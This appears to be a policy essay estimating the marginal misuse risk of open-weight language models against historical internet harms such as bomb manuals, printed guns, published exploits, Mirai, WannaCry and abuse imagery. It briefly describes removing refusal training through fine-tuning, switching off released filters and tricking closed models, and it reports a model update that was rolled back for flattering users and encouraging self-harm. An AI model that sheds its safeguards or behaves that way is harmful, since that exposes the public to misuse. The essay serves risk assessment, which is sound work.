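# Misuse Risks of Openly Downloadable Language Models Compared with Harms of the Open Internet

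## Open-weight models, dual use and marginal risk

A language model is a computer program that produces text or software code in response to a written request. Its abilities reside in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts as the program processes enormous amounts of text. The best-known models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. They can then run the model on their own hardware, change it and give copies to others without the developer knowing.

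Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much danger open-weight models bring. The open internet is the natural comparison because for three decades it has given anyone with a connection access to instructions and tools with harmful uses. Open-weight models could be worse if harm follows sooner after a dangerous ability first appears, or if they enable kinds of harm that web pages never did.

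### What people download

Most models called "open source" are more accurately called open-weight. Open-source software comes with what a stranger needs to rebuild it, but model developers usually publish the weights and withhold the training data. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a scale of access. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, customers can use it through an app, then through their own software, and then with some freedom to adapt it on the company's servers. Releases of the weights come after these levels.

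In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 4 November. The strongest American one is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Kimi at 337 points and Ergo at 323 on an index of general ability, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, and puts Kimi about three months behind. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists other prominent families by maker, including Alibaba's Qwen, Z.AI's GLM, Meta's Llama and Muse, and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Overall scores obscure differences between tasks. In the figures that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a software-engineering test, 77.9 to 71.2, but trails it on a science test, 35.7 to 67.9.

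A model that is free to download can still be hard to run. Kimi K3, from July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary desktop computer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, has about 20 billion parameters and fits on a good graphics card. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the largest models mainly help malicious actors who already have resources, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. That is probably right for now, though anyone with money can rent suitable hardware by the hour.

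### How a model differs from a web page

Before releasing a model, open or closed, developers normally give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but doesn't remove what it learned about chemistry or computer networks. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to write medical notes. Fine-tuning can also undo refusal training, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of examples is enough.

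Besides relying on refusals, companies with closed models filter inputs and outputs, close suspicious accounts, and can withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off.

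*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can access an open-weight model, they can customise it more freely, and they can run it locally. The developer cannot take it back or see what they do with it. Most of these properties are not new, because web pages share them. Once somebody has saved a page, its publisher cannot take that copy back, and nobody can see who reads it.

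A web page gives every reader the same text, and readers have to find it, judge whether it is correct and work out any steps the writer left out. A language model can answer a user's specific question and then follow-up questions, including why an attempt failed. Closed models do this under supervision. An open-weight model can respond in the same way, but like a saved web page, it cannot be recalled once someone has downloaded it. Downloadable software is the closest precedent on the internet, but an ordinary program does only the few jobs its author wrote it to do.

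### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

Many of the abilities that cause concern are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is finding flaws in software. A company that wants to repair its software and a thief who wants to break into it may send a model the same request, word for word. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even the provider of a closed model, who sees the requests, has trouble telling these users apart.

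Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated alternative. To measure it, researchers give one group of volunteers access to both a model and the web, and give a second group, called the internet-only control, access to the web alone. The uplift is the difference in success between the two groups.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Uplift concerns people at a task, whereas marginal risk concerns a whole society with its defences, and a rough formula shows why a number for one does not give a number for the other:

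expected harm = attempts × chance of success × share that defences miss × damage per case

Uplift raises an attacker's chance of success, but the added harm also depends on defenses and on how many people try. Suppose 1,000 people each send one fraudulent email, a model raises their chance of writing a convincing message from 10 to 20 percent, and mail filters stop 99 percent of convincing messages. The expected number of convincing messages that get through rises from one to two. Without the filters, the same uplift would raise it from 100 to 200. A model that does nothing for skilled attackers may still add a great deal of harm by multiplying the number of people who try.

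### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They applied it to the automated search for software flaws and to digitally altered sexual images of people who had not consented.

The analyst first defines a threat model, which states who would do what and with which resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, since finding flaws and writing malicious software call for separate analyses, and a lone hacker works differently from a state. The second step is to describe the existing risk. Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models, and makers of fake sexual images had Photoshop and face-swapping programs. Third, the analyst lists existing defences, such as layered security, rewards for people who report flaws, and online platforms' removal of known fake images. The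 fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what the older tools cause and existing defences can handle. Fifth, the analyst judges how difficult it would be to defend against the new harm, taking into account how models help defenders. Last, the analyst states the assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at flaw-finding with an open model. They judged its marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. But they judged the marginal risk considerable for the images, because people could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the result, and many such models ran on a phone or laptop, so containing them was no longer feasible.

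They also assessed seven earlier studies, covering misuse from phishing to biological weapons, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that research had not established the marginal risk, which does not mean that the risk was small. The paper was published in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open model, and its low estimate for flaw-finding is now out of date because it was based on what that generation could do. But its criticism still applied in November 2026, when Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

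In practice, the procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a danger. This works tolerably for harms like fraud, which first appear in small numbers and let evidence accumulate while the damage is still limited, but it works badly for a rare catastrophe, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet or provide a way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

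### Three baselines

"Existing technology" can mean the open web, closed models, or the open-weight models already in circulation, and people who disagree about marginal risk often have different ones in mind. In a harmless, invented example, 100 beginners each have a weekend to repair a stopped mechanical clock. Using the web alone, 20 would succeed, compared with 50 using the best closed model and 48 using the best existing open-weight model. A company then releases a new open-weight model, with which 50 would succeed.

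| Baseline | Successes with the baseline | Successes with the new release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Closed models | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Open-weight models already released | 48 | 50 | 2 |

A critic's claim that the release more than doubles a beginner's chances and the company's claim that it adds almost nothing can both be true.

Comparison with closed models also depends on whether their restrictions work. Suppose the provider of the closed model forbids clock repair. If the ban holds, its customers are back to the web and 20 successes, and the new release adds 30. If they can trick the model into helping, the new release adds nothing. OpenAI had to choose between these assumptions before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers compared the new model with three open-weight rivals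 and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that does not refuse requests. They reasoned that a determined attacker could get as much out of the ordinary o3 by trickery. This choice makes an open release look less risky, because it gives no credit to a closed provider's monitoring.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biological know-how, and about the same as other leading open-weight models. By those two baselines, the release added little. But the best models on the test also scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts, and comparing models with one another cannot show how much better they all do than a novice with a search engine.

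Small additions also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of fourteen releases helped the beginners repair two more clocks in a hundred than the one before, their successes would rise from 20 to 48, yet a developer who compared each release only with the previous one would never see much to worry about.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer whose rivals have already published similar weights can reasonably ask what its own would add. A government choosing between open release and supervised access needs to compare open models with closed ones, judging the closed models' safeguards by how they perform in practice. A comparison with the internet era has to use the web as its baseline. Tse and colleagues tie scrutiny to the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass it and lighter measures for those well below it. Because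 the frontier moves, a model of fixed ability would need less scrutiny every year, however much it could help a novice. The rule also suits a company like Z.AI, whose models trail the closed leaders. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by also recommending that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

### Faster, or different in kind

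Speed can be measured as three intervals. Time to availability runs from when an ability first exists to when it is freely available. Time to harm runs from free availability to the first documented harm. Time to response runs from that harm to a countermeasure that works.

All three intervals are harder to measure than to define. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the same overall score. That figure is a minimum because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached that score earlier with models they kept private. Time to harm can be measured only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to a model. Offline use on hardware the user controls leaves no provider with a record, so a long interval may mean that little happened or that nobody saw it. Time to response is hard to measure because taking down a download page hardly counts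 as a response while copies circulate elsewhere.

If open-weight models merely shorten these intervals, they cause familiar harms sooner. A filter can still catch a phishing message, for example, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. The difference is one of kind if more time with web pages would not have produced it. This happens when someone succeeds with a model who would have failed with web pages however long they searched, or when a defence that worked against web pages has no counterpart for model weights. The distinction blurs when defenders need a fixed amount of time. If hospitals take a year to repair a flaw in their equipment, and the means of exploiting it reach the public in three months instead of three years, the attack is not new, but the hospitals can no longer finish the repair before it comes.

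## Bomb manuals and gun files on the open internet

Bomb-making instructions are an early example of dangerous text becoming freely available. William Powell, an American teenager angry about the Vietnam War, wrote *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which was published in January 1971 and included instructions for making explosives and illegal drugs. Powell later turned against the book and tried to get it withdrawn, but the publisher owned the copyright and kept selling it. People shared copies and imitations on computer bulletin boards and later on the web, where no publisher could have withdrawn them.

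American bombers had never depended on the internet or on Powell's book. Benda and Doctor (2025), in *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States*, cite a count of 2,500 bombings within 18 months of 1971 and 1972, when the book was new and the web did not exist. Radical left-wing groups carried out many of them.

### The 1997 report and the 1999 law

In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Within hours, according to a news story that a Justice Department official repeated to the Senate, someone had posted directions for the same type of bomb online. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on spreading such information for criminal purposes, but Congress ordered a study instead. The US Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) concluded that anyone who wanted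 instructions could easily get them.

A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and other weapons, and one website offered more than 110 texts. Other sources of bomb-making information were written for innocent purposes, such as a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland. One bombing suspect told investigators that he had worked from a *Reader's Digest* article about a murder case.

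The US Department of Justice had less evidence about whether people used this material. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that the suspects had taken from the internet. In August 1996, two children, aged 11 and 14, burned themselves badly while following online instructions. But finding a text in a suspect's home does not prove that he needed it, and the Department gave no matching count for printed books, which appeared in most of the cases it described. The FBI had recorded an almost fourfold rise in bombing incidents between 1984 and 1994. Officials had no data on how much of that rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions, and the web can't have caused much of it, because few people were online before 1994.

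Published information helped even less for people who wanted the most destructive weapons. The Department knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, around half of which came with sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. The Department knew of no one who had built a nuclear explosive from published instructions. The material for such a bomb is scarce and closely guarded, and a better description of the bomb does not help someone who lacks that material.

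The Senate unanimously passed Feinstein's ban in 1995 and 1996, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it both times, as she complained during debate on the US Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). Worries about free speech contributed to the delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. The ban became law on 17 August 1999 as section 2 of the US Congress' *Public Law 106-54* (1999). Anyone who distributes bomb-making information intending it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or who gives it to a particular person knowing that this person intends such a crime, faces up to 20 years in prison.

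Someone who posts a manual for curious readers, with no such purpose, commits no offence under this law. The Constitution left little room for a broader ban. The Department had advised that the government generally cannot punish people for publishing lawfully obtained facts merely because some readers will misuse them. The law therefore applies to some distributors but does not remove the manuals from the internet.

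The three intervals vary greatly depending on what one counts. Time to availability was many decades for explosives in general, since printed manuals long preceded free online copies, but only hours for the Oklahoma City design. Time to harm is hard to determine from the Department's figures, because they cover more than eleven years and don't date the first case. It is easier to measure in a later example. In 2010 *Inspire*, a magazine linked to al-Qaeda, published instructions for one type of bomb. Benda and Doctor say this made the type especially popular with extremists. Two brothers used that type at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, less than three years after publication, and killed three people.

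The response took about four years if the 1999 law counts as the response. It probably shouldn't, because ordinary police work has stopped most bombers, and it existed before any of the texts went online.

### What happened to people who tried

In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues examined 223 terrorists in the United Kingdom, nearly all of them convicted, in cases from 1990 to 2014. Fifty-four percent had learned online about some aspect of what they planned to do, rising to 76 percent from 2012 onwards. Thirty-two percent had prepared for attacks with online material, such as manuals and videos, but only one in ten had used the internet to overcome a specific obstacle in planning an attack.

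That last figure comes closest to measuring uplift, since it concerns people whom the internet helped overcome an obstacle. They could still fail at other obstacles. Gill and colleagues cite two men who researched bomb-making online before attacking London and Glasgow Airport in 2007. Their London car bombs did not explode, and the only person who died at Glasgow was one of the attackers.

The percentages could be too low or too high. Gill and colleagues worked mainly from press reports and treated a behaviour as absent unless a source mentioned it, so they will have missed some online learning. But possessing a bomb manual can itself be a crime in Britain, so some people may be in the sample because they downloaded one.

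People who learned online also tended to have help from others. Their odds of having dealt with fellow extremists in person were more than four times as high as those of people who did not learn online. Lohmann's *Jihad on Main Street* examines 26 jihadist plots and attacks in the United States after September 2001 and judges seven of them serious. Lohmann attributes some plotters' ability to build serious bombs to contact with veteran organisations and access to training camps. But Faisal Shahzad spent weeks training in Pakistan, and his car bomb in Times Square in 2010 still failed to explode.

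Benda and Doctor counted outcomes in 110 cases from 2009 to 2024 in which federal prosecutors charged someone over a terrorist bomb plot or attack in the United States. Police and intelligence services stopped 80 percent before the attack began. About 9 percent failed for technical or operational reasons, and about 11 percent succeeded.

Only about 22 of the 110 plots went ahead, and about 10 of those, nearly half, failed. Lack of skill can account for at most 9 percent of all 110 outcomes, but this figure may understate its importance because the plots that the police stopped had no chance to fail. Some of the people whom the police stopped had never had to build anything. In Portland, Oregon, in 2010, for example, a man tried to set off what he believed was a vehicle bomb, but it was a dummy that undercover FBI agents had supplied.

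Materials are harder to assess. In 38 of the 110 cases, the plotters had acquired materials or ingredients but had not got far enough for investigators to tell how they would deliver a bomb. Nobody knows how many others gave up because they couldn't get materials, since people who give up early rarely end up in court.

*The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) compared attackers who became extremists in different ways. It reviewed professional assessments of 437 convicted extremists in England and Wales, 137 of whom had planned or carried out attacks.

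| Where the attackers radicalised | Number | Plot involved a bomb | Began the attack | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly online | 17 | 65% | 29% | 18% |
| Online and offline | 65 | 60% | 39% | 22% |
| Mainly offline | 55 | 49% | 66% | 58% |

The police or security services stopped every thwarted plot in the online group, and 84 and 87 percent of those in the other two groups. Bombs that failed to go off accounted for only 4 and 9 percent of the thwarted plots in those two groups. Kenyon and colleagues suggest that people who radicalise online leave traces that bring them to police attention. Attackers in the online group were also the most likely to announce their intentions online.

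I would not lean hard on the gap in completed attacks.

Eighteen percent of 17 is three people. The offline group's plots also included more vandalism and unarmed assault, which are easier to complete than a bombing. The sample leaves out attackers who died or escaped arrest, and where people picked up their beliefs is only a rough guide to where they learned to make weapons.

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, offers a reason why so much free instruction produced so few capable bombers. He distinguishes abstract technical knowledge, which a manual can pass on, from practical knowledge, which comes with experience. He argues that the internet spread plenty of technical knowledge but was not much use for gaining practical knowledge.

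### The printed gun

A 3D printer file requires less of its user than a manual does, because the printer makes the parts. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, released files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down, citing export controls on weapons. The group complied, but users had already copied the files to file-sharing sites.

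Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government had violated its right to free speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files. Several states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement from taking effect. Throughout the dispute, anyone who wanted the Liberator files could find them elsewhere.

Harm from printed guns came slowly. In October 2019 a gunman in Halle, Germany, killed two people with homemade weapons, some with printed parts, that jammed repeatedly. The best American figures come from Everytown, a gun control group that collected police data from 20 cities. Officers there recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024 (WUFT, 2025). That is still few compared with the tens of thousands of firearms that American police seize each year, according to The Daily Record's *Gun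 safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025). Some of the increase may reflect officers getting better at recognising printed guns, though that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold rise by itself.

For printed guns, the time to availability was days, because Wilson's group released the files almost as soon as the pistol had fired. The time to harm was about six years if Halle is counted as the first clear case, and perhaps less if earlier crimes went unnoticed. Officials responded within days, but the response did not work, and recoveries were still rising eleven years later.

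The early numbers were low because the Liberator was a poor weapon, printing one took patience and some skill, and American criminals could usually get a better gun in other ways. The first two obstacles weakened as hobbyists published better designs and printers became cheaper and more reliable. Criminals in much of the United States can still usually get a better gun in other ways, but this is less true in countries where ordinary guns are hard to buy.

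### The argument from past false alarms

The internet put bomb manuals within everyone's reach and no catastrophe followed, which could suggest that language models will not cause one either. Much of this reasoning is sound. Instructions were plentiful before the web, few people want to kill strangers, and the police catch most of those who try. Gill and colleagues summarise earlier work by Gill and Corner, which found that the internet changed how lone attackers learned but did not increase their number.

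The American bomb cases give a rough idea of how much harm better technical help could add. Of the 110 plots, about 22 got past the police and about 12 succeeded. If perfect instruction had made all 22 bombs work, successes would have risen from 12 to 22, less than double. Slightly more plots would have succeeded if the police had stopped 60 percent of them rather than 80 percent. In that case 44 would have got past the police, and about 24 would have succeeded at the old rate.

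This calculation assumes that the number of people who try and the harm each one does will stay the same, but either could change. People who never start because the task looks too hard don't appear in court records. Most completed jihadist attacks in Europe in recent years have been stabbings, although many of the plotters police arrested wanted to use bombs. If bombs became easier to make, some attackers might switch to a weapon that kills more people.

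The inference is weakest on practical knowledge. The US Department of Justice reported that in August 1996 a member of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, asked for an explosive recipe and got a detailed answer the next day. Another member complained that a recipe had nearly maimed him, and the reply mocked him without explaining what had gone wrong. If a language model correctly diagnoses such a failure, it provides some of the experience that Kenney found missing from online manuals. Experiments are needed to test whether models do this well enough to matter, and the most developed are the controlled trials in biology.

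Members of Islamic State have already given plotters in Europe tailored coaching through messaging apps, without producing many expert bombers. But skilled coaches are scarce, and a plotter who looks for one may find an informant. Using an open-weight model offline avoids that risk, although the chat logs on a seized computer may later serve as evidence. Many plotters also give themselves away by boasting, which using a model offline does not prevent.

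Better advice would not remove other limits, since a model cannot supply nuclear material or a wish to kill. The record on bombs is therefore more reassuring about weapons whose ingredients are hard to get than about weapons for which know-how is the main obstacle. It has little bearing on software for breaking into computers, which needs no ingredients.

A record without disasters is also weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If online instructions had carried a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years would still have been 21 percent. The specific obstacles that stopped attackers are better grounds for reassurance, but they can weaken even if the published information stays the same. In 2020, seven years after the Liberator, 32 recoveries of printed guns in 20 cities could reasonably have led an observer to call the alarm false, but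 the number of recoveries grew tenfold over the next four years.

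## Attack software and abuse imagery on the open internet

Someone who downloads a bomb manual or gun file still has to build the weapon, but someone who downloads a working attack program can run it the same day against computers on another continent. Images of child sexual abuse require no further step, because sharing them is itself a harm. Some of the harm from attack programs and abuse images did come faster, as we would expect if the need for skill and effort had held back would-be bombers.

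### The dispute over publishing software flaws

Intruders often get into a computer through a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something its makers never intended. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is the maker's repair. Security researchers have argued for decades about what someone who finds a flaw should do with it.

Supporters of full disclosure want people who find a software flaw to publish it at once, whether or not a patch exists. They argue that companies put off repairs while a flaw stays secret, and that publicity forces them to act. Users can also take precautions against a flaw they know about, such as switching off the affected feature, and some criminals may already know of it. Opponents reply that publication exposes the flaw to many attackers, few of whom would have found it themselves, before most users can do much about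 it. Eric Rescorla went further in 2004 and argued that finding flaws hardly improves the quality of software, so the benefits of disclosure don't justify the attacks that follow.

CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to security problems, took a middle approach. It received reports of flaws, then issued public warnings that linked to patches where they existed. Many researchers now give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, and publish when it runs out.

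Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, modelled the dispute from the attacker's side. An attacker pays once to write or obtain an exploit, and then a little for each attempt. In simplified form:

expected profit = attempts × (value of a captured computer × share of computers with the flaw × share of those without the patch − cost per attempt) − cost of the exploit

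Suppose a captured computer is worth $10, half of all computers have the flaw, each attempt costs one cent, and the attacker can make 10,000 attempts. If the exploit costs $20,000 to develop, the attack stops being profitable once about 60 percent of the affected computers have the patch. If somebody publishes the exploit for free, the attack stays profitable until 99.8 percent have it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a free exploit is much harder to defend against than a description of a flaw.

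Arora and colleagues used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Publishing a flaw without a patch raised attacks on it by about 0.74 per computer per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public lowered attacks by about 0.48 per computer per day.

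Patches also helped attackers. When a flaw and its patch were published together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for flaws published without a patch. Arora and colleagues suggest that a patch gives attackers new information that helps them write an exploit faster, while many users are slow to install the patch.

The estimates are rough. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and one analysis that left out the age of flaws and patches linked patching to more attacks. Honeypots also miss attackers who pick a particular victim. The evidence supports the claim by opponents of full disclosure that publishing a flaw without a patch brings attacks. It doesn't settle whether publication is worthwhile overall, because earlier work by Arora and others found that disclosure also made companies release patches sooner.

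### Metasploit and the expected flood of novices

Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a free collection of ready-made exploits with a common set of controls. Its defenders say that administrators need to attack their own systems to check whether a fix has worked. Commercial products already let wealthy customers do this, and Metasploit made it possible for everyone else. Critics feared that it would also help script kiddies, people who run other people's attack programs without understanding them.

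Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for those novices in almost four years of data from about 50 honeypot sites in 30 countries. They first ran Metasploit's attacks against one of their own sites to learn what traces each would leave. They then searched the records for similar traces and found about 19,000 groups of attacks. After they discarded the groups that probably had another cause, about 700 remained.

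Attacks peaked the day after Metasploit released an exploit and had largely stopped a day or two later. Some began before the official release. If novices had been the main users, attacks should have built up as word of a new exploit spread, and then tailed off. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier concluded that a small number of determined people were trying each new exploit systematically.

The study's method partly produced this pattern, because the strictest filter kept only groups whose busiest day fell within five days of a release. It would have excluded novices who turned up a month later. But the filter doesn't explain why the attacks were concentrated in one or two of those days. The study is better evidence that skilled attackers moved quickly than that novices stayed away.

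### Mirai, 21 days after publication

Mirai was a program for building a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. It took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, at first by trying default passwords that owners had never changed. The operator could then use the devices to flood a target with traffic until nobody else could reach it.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traced the first infections to 1 August 2016. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours. In September its operators attacked the French hosting company OVH and the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime. On 30 September Mirai's author posted the source code on a hackers' forum. According to Computerworld, malware writers often release their code so that copycats make it harder to tell who wrote the original.

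Twenty-one days later, on 21 October, a botnet built with Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Many people in North America and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours.

Mirai had done serious damage before anyone could download it, but publication gave more people access to the program. The control servers behind the Dyn attack shared no infrastructure with those of the original botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 such separate groups of servers, although they could not prove that each had a different operator. In late November someone added a way to infect another type of router, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000.

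Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers soon after that attack, and by the end of February 2017 the total had fallen to about 100,000. At one Colombian provider the count dropped by 98.5 percent, probably because the company intervened. Many of the cameras and recorders had no practical way to receive a patch. The police eventually caught the original developers, but, as SecurityWeek reported, variants of Mirai kept spreading because the code was public.

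### EternalBlue and a patch that came first

The US National Security Agency secretly developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked each victim's files and demanded a ransom. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

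| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai code published, 30 September 2016 | Dyn attack, 21 October 2016 | 21 |
| Windows patch, 14 March 2017 | EternalBlue published, 14 April 2017 | 31 |
| EternalBlue published, 14 April 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 28 |
| Windows patch, 14 March 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 59 |

Microsoft released a patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but the attack still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The health service's computing body had sent warnings in March and April.

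A patch protects only the computers that have it installed. Hospitals are wary of updates because installing them can interrupt equipment that staff need, and some machines depend on old software. WannaCry could spread without any mistake by a user, so one unpatched computer could infect others on the same network. If 90 percent of a million exposed computers are patched, a program like this can still attack the other 100,000.

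WannaCry's rapid spread ended on the first day because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the program checked before it ran. He did not know that this would disable it. Some computers remained unpatched even after the attack. On 27 June, 46 days after WannaCry, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, a destructive program that could also steal passwords and use them to get into patched computers.

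### Published exploits in 2026

Attackers now use many published exploits within hours. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) studied attacks on flaws with published exploit code and found that, from January to June 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours of the code's release. This figure excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so it is not the share of all published exploits that attackers use within two days.

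The figure also includes activity that may have done little damage. On 29 April 2026, a researcher published an exploit for a flaw in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. CrowdStrike saw widespread use of the exploit the next day, but about 94 percent of events in the first 24 hours involved testing based on the public code. A group CrowdStrike links to Belarus was active just over 20 hours after disclosure.

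React2Shell, a flaw in software behind many websites, shows how little time defenders may now have to install a patch before attacks begin. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that the flaw was disclosed and patches were released on 3 December 2025, and that working exploit code appeared the next day. Two groups linked to China began attacking within 24 hours, whereas hospitals had 59 days to prepare for WannaCry. CrowdStrike's staff investigated activity at more than 80 victims in the first four days.

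The 48 hours and the 16 days of 2003 measure different things, so they don't show that attackers have become eight times faster. Arora and colleagues timed the first attack on 14 decoys from the day a flaw became public, whereas CrowdStrike watches far more computers and counts from when exploit code appears. In 2026 CrowdStrike also began including automated attacks, which earlier editions left out, according to SiliconANGLE.

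Metasploit is a better comparison. Before 2007, its new exploits were already drawing a burst of attacks within a day of release. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes attacks on a flaw catalogued in 2022 within six days of the exploit's publication. Attackers have therefore long been quick to use published exploits, though this may have become more common.

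CrowdStrike says the trend predates the most capable AI models, although it expects them to speed up both the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits. The 88 percent figure is no reason to blame open-weight models, since it does not separate attackers who used one from those who used a closed model or none. Attackers also do not need a model to copy a published exploit. If models help attackers write their own exploits, the effect should appear earlier, between the discovery of a flaw and the first working code. In a separate report on 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) counted a 42 percent increase in flaws that attackers exploited before public disclosure, but the cause cannot be determined from that figure either.

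### Abuse imagery and the CyberTipline

Before the 1990s, people mostly traded images of child sexual abuse by post, in person or through magazines. The internet made copying free and finding other traders easy. In 1998 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, set up the CyberTipline to receive reports of suspected abuse. US law requires online companies to report abuse imagery when they become aware of it, but not to search for it.

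The early figures in the table come from Axios' *New York Times investigation finds massive spike in online child sex abuse* (2019). The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), by NCMEC's chief legal officer, and the last from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 1998 | more than 3,000 |
| 2014 | more than 1 million |
| 2018 | 18.4 million |
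| 2023 | 36.2 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million |

Much of the early growth in reports of child sexual abuse imagery came from companies starting to look for it. *Rethinking the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery on the Internet* (Bursztein, Bright and colleagues, 2019) found that company reports first outnumbered those from the public in July 2009, around the time Microsoft released PhotoDNA, a tool for recognising known images. Company reports then roughly doubled every year. The CyberTipline received 565,000 reports in its first ten years and 9.6 million in 2017 alone.

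Bursztein and colleagues called this growth exponential. With more years of data, Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, found that a straight line fitted much better from 2014 onwards, with reports rising by about 3.9 million each year. Grimm attributed most of the increase to the growing number of social media accounts and found no significant effect from the Covid-19 pandemic.

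His own figures suggest that growth in accounts explains the smaller part of the increase. Reports rose more than thirtyfold between 2014 and 2023, while reports per 1,000 accounts rose from about one to almost eight, so growth in accounts can explain only about a fourfold increase. The rest must come from more abuse imagery per account, better detection or changes in what companies report, and the totals alone do not show how much each contributed.

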